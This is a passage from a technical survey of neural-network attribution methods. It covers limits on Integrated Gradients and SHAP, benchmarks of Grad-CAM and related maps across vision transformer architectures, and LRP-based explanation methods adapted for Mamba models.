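The theorem extends this to many features under two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes one is asking about, as a black image normally does. And the possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this. Now let a user decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "rising" and "falling", from the feature's scores alone. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, and both refer to the worst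 model that fits. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip, which ignores the scores, does equally well, with 0.5 for both. The proof uses the same reasoning as the table. Whatever the model does near the input, one can change it elsewhere so that the method returns any desired score.

This rules out two common uses of Integrated Gradients and SHAP, at least without further knowledge of the model: advising a rejected loan applicant whether to raise or lower some figure, and concluding from a score near zero that an X-ray classifier ignores a watermark. The same construction gives models that behave identically near an input but receive different scores. Someone can also deliberately alter a map without changing the model's outputs.

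A worst-case theorem doesn't settle whether explanation methods do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) sometimes did much better. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing. But the features there were single pixels, which rarely matter much by themselves, so this result is weaker evidence about maps that people read region by region.

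Many uses of these methods remain valid despite the theorem. The scores are correct for a linear model. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. When a model is a sum of separate functions, Integrated Gradients gives the exact effect of moving each feature from the baseline to its present value. That effect is legitimate to measure, but it differs from the effect of a small further change in the feature. The theorem doesn't apply to methods such as rollout, because they are not complete, but this doesn't guarantee that their scores are right.

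Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then answering it by changing the input and rerunning the model. They calculate that, if the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5 percent change in ten pixels of a watermark can move the output by more than 1 percent. The test detects such an effect more than 90 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this brute-force check suits a specific suspicion about a small part of the input.

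## Do the methods keep their quality from one vision architecture to another?

Gradient and perturbation methods don't require an image classifier to have particular components, but Grad-CAM, attention rollout and AttnLRP rely on components that newer vision transformers have changed or dropped. Swin computes attention only among patches in the same small window, and shifts the windows from layer to layer. PVT-v2 reduces the number of keys and values each patch can attend to. MaxViT alternates between attention within blocks and attention across a sparse grid that spans the image. MobileViT mixes convolutions with transformer layers. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which never computes the full table of token-to-token weights.

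| | Spatial grid at the end | Classifier averages the grid | Class token | Full softmax attention matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Methods that need it* | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM, to be exact | Rollout | Rollout, AttnLRP |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Yes | No | No attention |
| ViT-B/16 | Only after reshaping the patch tokens | No, it uses the class token | Yes | Yes |
| Swin-B | Yes, 7 by 7 | Yes | No | Only within windows |
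| PVT-v2-B2 | Yes, 7 by 7 | Yes | No | No, keys and values are reduced |
| MaxViT-S | Yes, 7 by 7 | Yes | No | Only within blocks and across the sparse grid |
| MobileViT-v2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EfficientViT-B1 and B2 | Yes, 7 by 7 | Yes | No | No, attention is linear |

Nishankar and colleagues therefore report rollout and AttnLRP only for ViT-B/16 in their benchmark of 13 methods on these eight networks. AttnLRP's software can fall back on generic rules for other kinds of attention, but the benchmark leaves those results out because a poor map would show only that the generic rules work badly.

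### How well do the rankings transfer?

Nishankar and colleagues made maps of the predicted class for 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. They tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, rollout, AttnLRP, six gradient methods and three perturbation methods. Their version of the pointing game counts a hit if the highest point of the map lies in the smallest upright rectangle around the object.

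Eleven methods ran on all eight networks. For each pair of networks, the researchers ranked these methods by pointing score on each network and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.35, with a 95 percent interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Identical rankings would give 1, and randomly shuffled ones gave 0.00 on average. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

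Much of this disagreement comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Without them, the average correlation, recalculated from the published scores, rises to 0.60. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, two very different networks, it rises to 0.87, so the other nine methods rank in nearly the same order on both.

The table shows the pointing scores of four methods. The last two columns give the maps' average energy, which is the share of a map's total value that falls inside the object's outline.

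| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM++, pointing | Integrated Gradients, pointing | SmoothGrad, pointing | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
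| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM's pointing score falls from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, where it ranks last. Nishankar and colleagues describe it as the top method on the hierarchical networks, Swin and PVT-v2, but it ranks fifth on PVT-v2 by their scores. Integrated Gradients is close to chance on ViT, Swin, PVT-v2 and MaxViT but does well on EfficientViT. SmoothGrad has the best average rank, and its lowest score is 0.70.

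### Why the pointing scores flatter the maps

The rectangles cover 59 percent of the picture on average, so a random point scores about 0.6. Rollout's score of 0.64 on ViT-B/16 is barely better than that. Most rectangles are also near the centre, so a map with a single peak in the middle of every picture would do well without using the model. A score of 1.00 shows only that the highest point always fell within a large central area.

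The energy scores are much harder to inflate. Grad-CAM's three perfect pointing scores correspond to energy scores of 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55. The energy test covered six of the methods, and none averaged more than 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, a variance-based relative of SmoothGrad, matches or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

A score of 0.60 is better than it may sound. Suppose an object fills 18 percent of the picture, and a map has the value 1 everywhere on the object and 0.15 everywhere else. The object's share of the energy is then

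$$\frac{0.18 \times 1}{0.18 \times 1 + 0.82 \times 0.15} \approx 0.59$$

Weak attribution spread across the background is therefore enough to lower the score this far. Gradient maps tend to have scattered speckle there, and the cells of a coarse Grad-CAM map extend past the object's edge. The benchmark also takes the absolute value of every map, so strong evidence against a class counts as energy too. Some of the energy outside the object may also correctly show that the model uses the background, as with the boat classifier.

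### Does faithfulness transfer?

The benchmark can't be used to judge this well, because its main faithfulness score doesn't separate the methods. Faithfulness correlation is computed by changing 224 pixels at a time, 20 times per image, and correlating the change in the model's output with the total attribution of the changed pixels. The average scores for all methods and networks lie between −0.072 and 0.085.

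Nishankar and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether some methods consistently rank above others across the eight networks. It gave p = 0.57, meaning that if all the methods were equally good, differences at least this large would appear 57 percent of the time. The same test found significant differences between the methods' pointing scores, with a corrected p-value below 0.001.

The settings may largely explain this result. If two quantities are unrelated, a correlation computed from 20 pairs has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$. The median standard deviation across images in the benchmark was 0.234, so the scores for individual images vary about as much as they would by chance. Changing less than half a percent of an image's 50,176 pixels probably has too little effect on the output to measure. Larger groups of pixels or more runs might give a clearer result.

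A related score, the faithfulness estimate, covers 448 pixels at a time. The plain gradient scores highest on Swin, PVT-v2, MaxViT and EfficientViT-B2, although on all four its highest point lands on the object hardly more often than chance. SmoothGrad, the best method overall at pointing, scores −0.269 on PVT-v2 and −0.328 on MaxViT. After correction for the study's five tests, the differences between methods just miss the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). If a larger test confirms these differences, choosing a method by its pointing score could mean choosing one of the least faithful.

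### Why some methods fail on some networks

Nishankar and colleagues propose several explanations. Their measurements support parts of these, but the causes are mostly conjecture.

#### Flat features under linear attention

EfficientViT has a 7 by 7 grid like those of Swin and PVT-v2, so a missing grid can't explain Grad-CAM's failure. On 20 images, the strength of the final features varied less from place to place in EfficientViT (standard deviation 0.29 times the mean) than in Swin (0.56 times). The researchers suggest that linear attention evens out the features by letting every location draw on the whole image, and that Grad-CAM then produces a sharp peak in the wrong place.

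The flatter features were measured, but the rest of this explanation is untested. ViT-B/16 and MaxViT also let information spread across the whole image, and Grad-CAM scores 0.93 and 1.00 on them. The feature comparison covered only two architectures, which differ in many other ways.

EfficientViT seems to respond to the object. On the B2 version, VarGrad puts 57 percent of its energy on the object, while Grad-CAM puts only 27 percent there. This suggests the problem is in how Grad-CAM combines the features. If the classifier has hidden layers after the grid, averaging the gradients can misplace the evidence, as in the earlier two-location examples. A HiResCAM map from the same layer would help show whether this is happening.

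#### The denominator in Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ changes Grad-CAM's channel weights to cover objects more completely. It adds up the positive slopes of a channel, giving each location its own coefficient:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^{kc}\,\text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right), \qquad \alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y_c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y_c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2} + \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y_c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^3}}$$

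$Y_c$ is the class score, and the sum over $a$ and $b$ covers all locations in channel $k$. If the score is a linear function of the feature maps, its second and third derivatives are zero and the coefficient is 0/0. A common solution is to use the exponential of the logit as $Y_c$. If the logit is linear in the activation and has slope $g$, the second and third derivatives are $g^2 Y_c$ and $g^3 Y_c$, and the coefficient simplifies to

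$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{1}{2 + g\sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k}$$

Only positive slopes count towards the channel weight, and activations can't be negative after a ReLU, so the coefficient's denominator is at least 2. Transformer features can be negative, which allows the denominator to approach zero. With a slope of 0.1, a channel whose activations sum to −19.9 gets a coefficient of 100, while a sum of −20.1 gives −100.

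Grad-CAM++ maps behave erratically on some transformers. Nishankar and colleagues slightly altered each of 100 images three times and recorded the largest relative change in each image's map. On ViT-B/16, the median change was 2.03 with Grad-CAM++ and 0.24 with Grad-CAM. The highest value for Grad-CAM++ was 523. On MaxViT, Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for 78 of the 100 images. On Swin and PVT-v2, the two methods were almost equally stable.

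The researchers attribute this pattern to global attention. They argue that when every token affects every other, the denominator includes a sum of many terms with varying signs, and this sum can cancel the rest of the denominator. Attention within windows would leave fewer terms in the sum and keep the denominator away from zero.

This explanation has a gap, because the derivatives depend only on what the network does between the chosen layer and the score. For Swin and PVT-v2, the benchmark uses the final grid, which comes after all the attention layers, so the type of attention can't affect the derivatives in the way described. The benchmark also uses the final grid for MaxViT, yet Grad-CAM++ fails there. Channels with large negative sums are a simpler possible cause, but the benchmark reports only the unstable maps, not the denominators needed to check this.

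#### Windows and noise

VarGrad is extremely unstable on Swin, with an average change of 73.5, compared with 0.61 on ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues note that a few extreme images dominate the average. They hypothesize that noise makes tokens near the edge of a window cross into the next one. This can't be literally true, because noise changes pixel values but not patch positions.

Stability is not a sign of quality, because a method that returned the same blank map for every image would be perfectly stable. Rollout is the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with an average change of 0.09, but its maps are nearly flat.

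#### The 7 by 7 grid

The best-supported explanation is that the square blocks visible in many Grad-CAM maps come from enlarging a coarse grid. Swin, PVT-v2 and MaxViT end in a 7 by 7 grid, and the software enlarges each cell to 32 by 32 pixels. The block edges match the cell edges. The blocks appear with both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and also in networks without shifted windows.

A coarse grid limits how well a map can follow an outline, but it doesn't explain the differences in energy scores. Grad-CAM's energy score is higher on MaxViT (0.60), which has 49 cells, than on ViT-B/16 (0.56), which has 196.

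### Where to attach Grad-CAM in a vision transformer

A vision transformer offers several places to attach Grad-CAM, and researchers often don't say which one they used. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, most of which don't fully describe the procedure. They list six possible sources in each block of the transformer, here in the order of computation:

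1. the tokens after the normalization that precedes attention
2. the attention matrices
3. the output of each attention head
4. the tokens after the normalization that follows attention
5. the output of the small network that processes each token separately
6. the final output of the block

The pytorch-grad-cam library uses the tokens before attention, and so did Nishankar and colleagues for ViT-B/16.

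The choice matters especially in the last block. If the classifier uses only the class token, the patch tokens have zero gradients from the heads' output through to the block's final output, which covers the last four places on the list. This is because the class token takes information from the patches for the last time in the attention step.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) attaches Grad-CAM to the last block's second normalization layer, which comes after attention. In a model that classifies from the class token, the channel weights at this layer come entirely from that token if the software includes it when averaging the gradients. If the software leaves it out, all the weights are zero and the map is blank.

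At other layers, it hardly matters whether Grad-CAM includes the class token's gradient. *LeGrad* (2024) tested Grad-CAM on ViT-B with and without that gradient and found that including it improved the results only slightly. The patches must still have had useful gradients at the layer it used.

#### Why the older and newer results differ

Grad-CAM did badly on ViT-Base in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, scoring below rollout, but did well in the 2026 benchmark, with a pointing score of 0.93 to rollout's 0.64. The choice of layer may help explain the difference, because the older test attached Grad-CAM to the class token's attention weights instead of the token vectors.

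The earlier example with a single attention head shows the weakness of this choice. The attention weights there were 0.2 and 0.6, with slopes of 5 and −1 for "cat" and −1 and 2 for "dog". Grad-CAM averages the slopes before multiplying:

| Class | Average slope | Grad-CAM map | Actual contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | (0.4, 1.2) | (1.0, −0.6) |
| Dog | 0.5 | (0.1, 0.3) | (−0.2, 1.2) |

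The cat map is brightest on patch 2, which is evidence against the cat class. After rescaling, it is also identical to the dog map. The maps can differ between classes with ViT-Base's 12 heads, but the newer test applies Grad-CAM to token vectors, which gives it 768 channels to combine instead of 12.

The layer is probably not the only reason for the difference. The older study measured overlap with outlined objects and accuracy after masking pixels, while the newer one tested whether a single point fell inside a rectangle. Eshghi and colleagues avoid comparing scores from incompatible protocols for this reason. Running Grad-CAM from both layers on the same images with the same tests would show how much the layer matters.

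Grad-CAM can give different results in different software even when it is applied to the same layer. In the main benchmark, Grad-CAM maps for ViT-B/16 changed by an average of 1.94 when Nishankar and colleagues slightly altered the image. When they reran the test on 100 images with a simple program of their own, the average was 0.27. They describe both versions as using the tokens before attention in the last block. Reporting only that Grad-CAM was used on a vision transformer therefore leaves out details that can change the result severalfold.

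### How much weight can the benchmark bear?

The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. Grad-CAM's pointing score is 0.70 on the 9-million-parameter EfficientViT-B1 and 0.55 on the 24-million-parameter B2. Both use linear attention, so the type of attention can't explain the gap. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* suggests that size has no simple effect on how well maps locate objects, but size could still be a cause in this comparison.

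The benchmark also used one random seed and one setting for each measure, without searching for the best Grad-CAM layer in each network. With only eight networks, the average ranks of two methods, on a scale of 1 to 11, must differ by more than 5.34 to count as significant. For pointing, the benchmark establishes only that the top-ranked method, SmoothGrad, beats the plain gradient and Input×Gradient. Grad-CAM's lead on several networks is not statistically secure.

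Some of the scores may also come from fewer than 1,000 images. For PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1, all 33 pointing scores are multiples of 0.02, such as 0.62, 0.88 and 0.90. This would be expected with 50 images, where each image counts for 0.02, but extremely unlikely with 1,000. With 50 images, a score of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about ±0.13.

Even so, Grad-CAM probably does fail on EfficientViT-B2. Its pointing score there is 0.43 below its score on ResNet-50, and its energy score is the lowest of any tested method on any network. It is less certain that Grad-CAM would fail on other networks with linear attention, because both examples come from the same family.

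### Comparing maps with human gaze

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution maps with recordings of where people looked. It used Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM on ResNet-50, and the LRP method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf on ViT-Base. For Vision Mamba, a state-space model, it used MambaLRP, a version of LRP for such models. Because it used no method on more than one network, it can't show whether the method or the network caused a difference in the results.

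The gaze recordings for the bird photographs came from 25 non-experts who had to tell similar species apart. One radiologist viewed the chest X-rays, and 20 people looked freely at the face photographs. Stefani and colleagues rescaled the values in each attribution map and gaze map to sum to 1, then compared the maps in several ways. Jensen–Shannon similarity is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two maps rise and fall in the same places. Each cell in the table gives the similarity followed by the correlation on the test images.

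| Network and method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
| ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM | 0.60 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| ViT-Base, LRP with gradients | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.46 |
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.82 / −0.01 | 0.36 / −0.11 |

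Stefani and colleagues conclude that a network's design strongly affects how its explanations compare with human attention. They describe convolutional networks as focusing more broadly and vision transformers as focusing on small details. But the explanation methods alone could produce such a difference, because their Grad-CAM maps have a 14 by 14 grid and their ViT maps a 28 by 28 grid. The ViT maps can therefore show finer detail regardless of what the networks focus on.

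The choice of method strongly affects the X-ray results. Replacing Grad-CAM with Score-CAM on the same ResNet-50 raises the similarity from 0.55 to 0.74. This difference of 0.19 is much larger than the 0.07 between ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM and ViT-Base, which scores 0.48.

Training matters as well. Freezing most of ViT-Base and training only its classifier and class token raised similarity on the X-rays from 0.48 to 0.65, but lowered accuracy from 81 to 74 percent and the correlation with gaze from 0.16 to −0.04. This comparison keeps the architecture and the method the same, so it is better evidence than the comparisons between networks. Training also confounds those comparisons, because Vision Mamba had most of its weights frozen and the main ViT-Base model did not.

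Vision Mamba's result on the X-rays is especially hard to interpret because it has the highest similarity in the table but a correlation of about zero. Stefani and colleagues take this to mean that the map marks the right region but with the wrong strengths within it. However, two broad maps can overlap heavily even when their stronger and weaker areas don't match. Suppose a gaze map gives four regions of a picture shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and the attribution map gives them 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The similarity is about 0.99 and the correlation is exactly zero. If the radiologist's gaze covered much of the scan, an attribution map spread over most of the picture would have a high similarity without identifying anything. Vision Mamba was also the least accurate of the networks on the X-rays, at 64 percent.

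Agreement with gaze measures plausibility. Stefani and colleagues say that they don't mean to rank the networks by how human their maps look. Running the same method on all three networks, such as plain gradients or SmoothGrad, could show whether the networks themselves differ.

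## How are the methods rebuilt for Mamba and other new architectures?

Mamba models have no attention matrix, so attention rollout and attention-based relevance propagation can't be applied directly. Some researchers derive a matrix of token-to-token weights from Mamba's computations and use it in the older methods. Others skip this matrix and write new layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rules for Mamba's layers.

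### A running state written as a table of weights

A state-space layer goes through the tokens in order and updates a running state $h_t$ at each one:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the value of token $t$ in one channel and $y_t$ is the layer's output. $\bar A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $\bar B_t$ sets how strongly the new token affects the state, and $C_t$ sets how the layer computes its output from the state. Earlier state-space models used the same three quantities for every token. Mamba computes them from the input, so it can keep some tokens and let others fade, which is why researchers call its layers selective.

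In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) unroll this recurrence. Starting from an empty state, three steps give

$$\begin{aligned} y_1 &= C_1\bar B_1 x_1 \\ y_2 &= C_2\big(\bar B_2 x_2 + \bar A_2\bar B_1 x_1\big) \\ y_3 &= C_3\big(\bar B_3 x_3 + \bar A_3\bar B_2 x_2 + \bar A_3\bar A_2\bar B_1 x_1\big) \end{aligned}$$

Each output is a weighted sum of the tokens so far, as in an attention head. The weight that token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$ is

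$$\alpha_{ij} = C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar A_k\Big)\bar B_j$$

For a numerical example, let the state be a single number, with $\bar B = (1, 1, 0.5)$, $C = (1, 1, 2)$, $\bar A_2 = 0.5$ and $\bar A_3 = 0.8$. The table is then

$$\alpha = \begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.8&1.6&1\end{bmatrix}$$

If the three tokens have the values 5, 1 and 2, the last output is $0.8 \times 5 + 1.6 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 7.6$, the same number the recurrence produces. As with ordinary attention, a token's weight alone is a poor guide to its contribution. Token 1 has the smallest weight in the last row but contributes 4 of the 7.6.

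The table also differs from a softmax attention matrix in that its rows needn't sum to one and its entries can be negative. There are far more of these tables than attention matrices, because every channel has its own. The Tiny version of Vision Mamba, an image classifier that replaces the vision transformer's attention with Mamba layers, has 384 channels, while the comparable transformer, DeiT-Tiny, has 3 attention heads.

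### Rollout and gradients on the new table

For rollout, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf average the tables of all channels in a layer, add the identity matrix, and multiply the results across layers. Vision Mamba processes the patches in both directions, so they add the two directions' tables. Averaging is riskier here than in a transformer because the weights can be negative and cancel out. If one channel gives a patch a weight of 0.8 and another gives it −0.8, the average is zero, even though both channels used the patch.

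Their class-specific method, Mamba-Attribution, adapts the LRP method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. For each layer it computes

$$\bar A_l = I + \big(\overline{\nabla y'_l} \odot \overline{\alpha_l}\big)^+$$

where the bars on the right-hand side denote averages over channels, and $y'_l$ is the layer's output after a gate has scaled it. The slopes therefore belong to the output instead of the attention weights, which brings in the effect of the gate. But this gives one slope per token, where the transformer method has one for every pair of tokens.

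Averaging the slopes and the weights separately can also cancel evidence. If one channel has a weight of 0.8 and a slope of 1, and another has a weight of −0.8 and a slope of −1, each product is 0.8 in favour of the class, but both averages are zero, so the map shows nothing. Grad-CAM loses evidence in a similar way when it averages slopes before multiplying.

The tests used the small versions of Vision Mamba and the vision transformer, with the same masking and segmentation procedures as for ViT-Base.

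| Model and method | Positive test (lower is better) | Negative test (higher is better) | Segmentation mIoU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Mamba, raw weights | 17.3 | 34.0 | 45.1 |
| Vision Mamba, rollout | 18.8 | 41.9 | 51.5 |
| Vision Mamba, Mamba-Attribution | 16.6 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
| Transformer, raw attention | 20.7 | 40.8 | 36.9 |
| Transformer, rollout | 20.6 | 43.5 | 47.9 |
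| Transformer, relevance with gradients | 15.4 | 48.1 | 60.6 |

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf warn against using these scores to decide which model is easier to explain. Vision Mamba tends to lose accuracy faster in both tests, perhaps because blacked-out patches disrupt it more.

Comparing methods within each model is fairer, and by that comparison gradients help Vision Mamba much less than they help the transformer. On Vision Mamba, the gap between the negative and positive scores is 23.1 for rollout and 23.0 for the gradient-based Mamba-Attribution, whose gain on one test cancels its loss on the other. On the transformer, adding gradients and relevance widens the gap from 22.9 to 32.7. The researchers suggest that their class-specific method needs further adjustment.

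The position of the class token also affects the maps. One version of Vision Mamba puts it at the end of the sequence and another puts it in the middle. Averaged over the whole test set, the patches nearest the class token had the most influence on it, probably because a distant token's weight in the formula includes a factor $\bar A_k$ for every token in between, and these factors normally shrink it. With the class token in the middle, the maps tend to highlight the middle rows of the picture, where the subject of a photograph often is. This alone could improve the maps' overlap with labelled objects.

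### What the table leaves out

The table covers only the recurrence. A Mamba block also contains a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, SiLU activations, linear layers and a gate that multiplies the recurrence's output. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, fold most of these into a fuller table:

$$H = W\,\alpha\,Z\,M$$

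$M$ represents the convolution, $Z$ the activation after it, $\alpha$ the recurrence and $W$ the gate.

The additions can change how the tokens rank in importance. If the convolution averages each token with the one before it, and we ignore the activation, the last row of the example changes from $(0.8, 1.6, 1)$ to $(1.2, 1.3, 0.5)$, so token 3 drops from second place to last. If the gate for the last token is 0.1, the whole row shrinks to a tenth. The original table would look the same even if the gate, and therefore the block's output for that token, were zero.

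Wolf and colleagues report that the fuller table gives better explanations for both images and text. They derive similar tables for Mamba-2 and for other models with a running state, such as RWKV and Griffin. They leave out the linear layers at the start and end of the Mamba block because these don't mix tokens. Those layers still affect how much a token's information matters to the output, as the feed-forward networks do in a transformer.

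In $y = Hx$, the table $H$ itself depends on $x$, so the block is not linear, and replacing a word changes the table as well as the values. The division between table and values is also partly a choice. The block multiplies the gate by the recurrence's output, and one could just as well treat the output as the weight instead of the gate.

### LRP rules for Mamba

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) start with plain Input×Gradient and find three places in a Mamba block where conservation fails, meaning that the total relevance changes as it passes backward.

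One is the SiLU activation, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid curve. The product of input and gradient is

$$x\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = y\frac{\partial f}{\partial y} + x^2\sigma'(x)\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}$$

The last term makes the input's relevance differ from the output's under Input×Gradient. For example, with $x = -2$ the output is about −0.24. If the score's slope with respect to the output is 1, the output's relevance is also about −0.24, but Input×Gradient assigns the input +0.18, which has the wrong sign. MambaLRP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant in the backward pass, so the input receives exactly the output's relevance.

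The recurrence creates a surplus because its parameters depend on the tokens. Suppose $\bar B_t$ equals the token's value. A token of 3 then adds $3 \times 3 = 9$ to the state. The slope of $x^2$ at 3 is 6, so Input×Gradient assigns the token $3 \times 6 = 18$, twice what it added. MambaLRP holds $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ constant, which turns the selective layer into an ordinary state-space layer for this one input. In the three-token example, the tokens then receive 4, 1.6 and 2, which are their exact shares of the 7.6 total.

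Holding the parameters constant means that token 3 gets no credit for helping to set $\bar A_3 = 0.8$, which determined how much of tokens 1 and 2 survived. A word whose main effect is to make the model forget what came before could therefore look irrelevant. LRP for transformers has the same limitation when it holds attention weights fixed.

The gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which doubles the relevance, as in an attention head. MambaLRP passes half to each factor:

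$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\,z_A z_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{const}}$$

Here $z_A$ is the recurrence's output, $z_B$ is the gate, and the brackets mark a quantity that the backward pass treats as constant. The equation leaves the output unchanged and halves its gradient. AttnLRP splits products the same way. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried holding the gate constant, which is close to treating it as part of the weights, as in the fuller table. Holding the gate constant lowered the perturbation score from 1.978 to 1.577 on film reviews and from 4.715 to 3.592 on photographs.

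With these changes, and known repairs for normalization and convolution layers, ordinary Input×Gradient produces the map. The relevances then add up to nearly the model's score, and the remaining difference comes from biases.

#### How it compares with the attention-based methods

The main score is the area between two removal curves, as in the tests of AttnLRP, so higher is better and a random ranking scores about zero. The text columns below are for a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, and the last column is for Vision Mamba.

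| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | Sentence pairs | Emotions in tweets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | −0.043 | −1.434 | 0.083 | −1.533 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.675 | −1.908 | −0.747 | −4.228 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 4.314 | 1.217 |
| Rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.292 | 0.530 | 2.427 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 3.849 | 2.676 |
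| LRP with only the normalization repair | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 5.094 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 5.637 | 4.715 |

MambaLRP leads in every column and also for the two smaller language models. On text, LRP with only the normalization repair already beats the attention-based methods on three of the four datasets and almost ties with Mamba-Attribution on the fourth. So a good part of MambaLRP's lead on text doesn't depend on the rules written for Mamba, while on photographs those rules account for nearly all of the lead.

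SmoothGrad does well on film reviews with the smallest model, scoring 1.377, but scores below random on all four text datasets with the largest, where its maps rank the words in roughly the wrong order. Testing it only on the small model would not have revealed this failure.

Most of the benefit of the three Mamba-specific rules comes from the one for the recurrence. Leaving it out lowers the score on photographs from 4.715 to 0.144, while leaving out the gate rule lowers it to 4.022 and leaving out the SiLU rule to 4.618. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call all three rules essential, which overstates the importance of the SiLU rule. The 0.144 is also surprisingly low, given that LRP without any of the three rules scores 2.548. Either the rules work badly when one is missing, or the implementations behind the two scores differ in some other way.

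The comparison is also weaker on text because no code existed for applying the attention-based methods to Mamba language models, so the MambaLRP team wrote its own. For Vision Mamba, the team used the original code, and MambaLRP outperformed both attention-based methods by a large margin.

#### A right answer from the wrong sentence

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey in long filler text and asked a Mamba model to repeat the passkey. In one case the model correctly answered 6300. The text gave the passkey as 6300, but it also contained an instruction to pass a key to room 6300. MambaLRP assigned high relevance to the room number, so they conclude that the model took its correct answer from the room number instead of the sentence giving the passkey.

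A test that checked only the answer would have missed this. But the conclusion depends on the map, and changing the room number to 6400 would show whether the model copied it from there.

### Fast code that never builds the table

Rollout and related methods need the attention weights, but even in ordinary transformers, fast attention programs return only the finished output. These programs fuse the whole attention step into one routine, which saves memory by computing the weights in small blocks and discarding each block after use. The user therefore has to compute the weights again from the queries and keys.

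The computing time is manageable, since comparing every query with every key is about half the arithmetic of the attention step. Memory is the bigger problem. For 10,000 tokens, one head's table takes 200 megabytes at two bytes per number, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs about 205 gigabytes for all 1,024 tables. Rollout can avoid storing them all at once by starting with the final token's row in the last layer, multiplying it by one layer's averaged table at a time and discarding each table afterwards. Attention with gradients needs a second table of the same size for the gradients.

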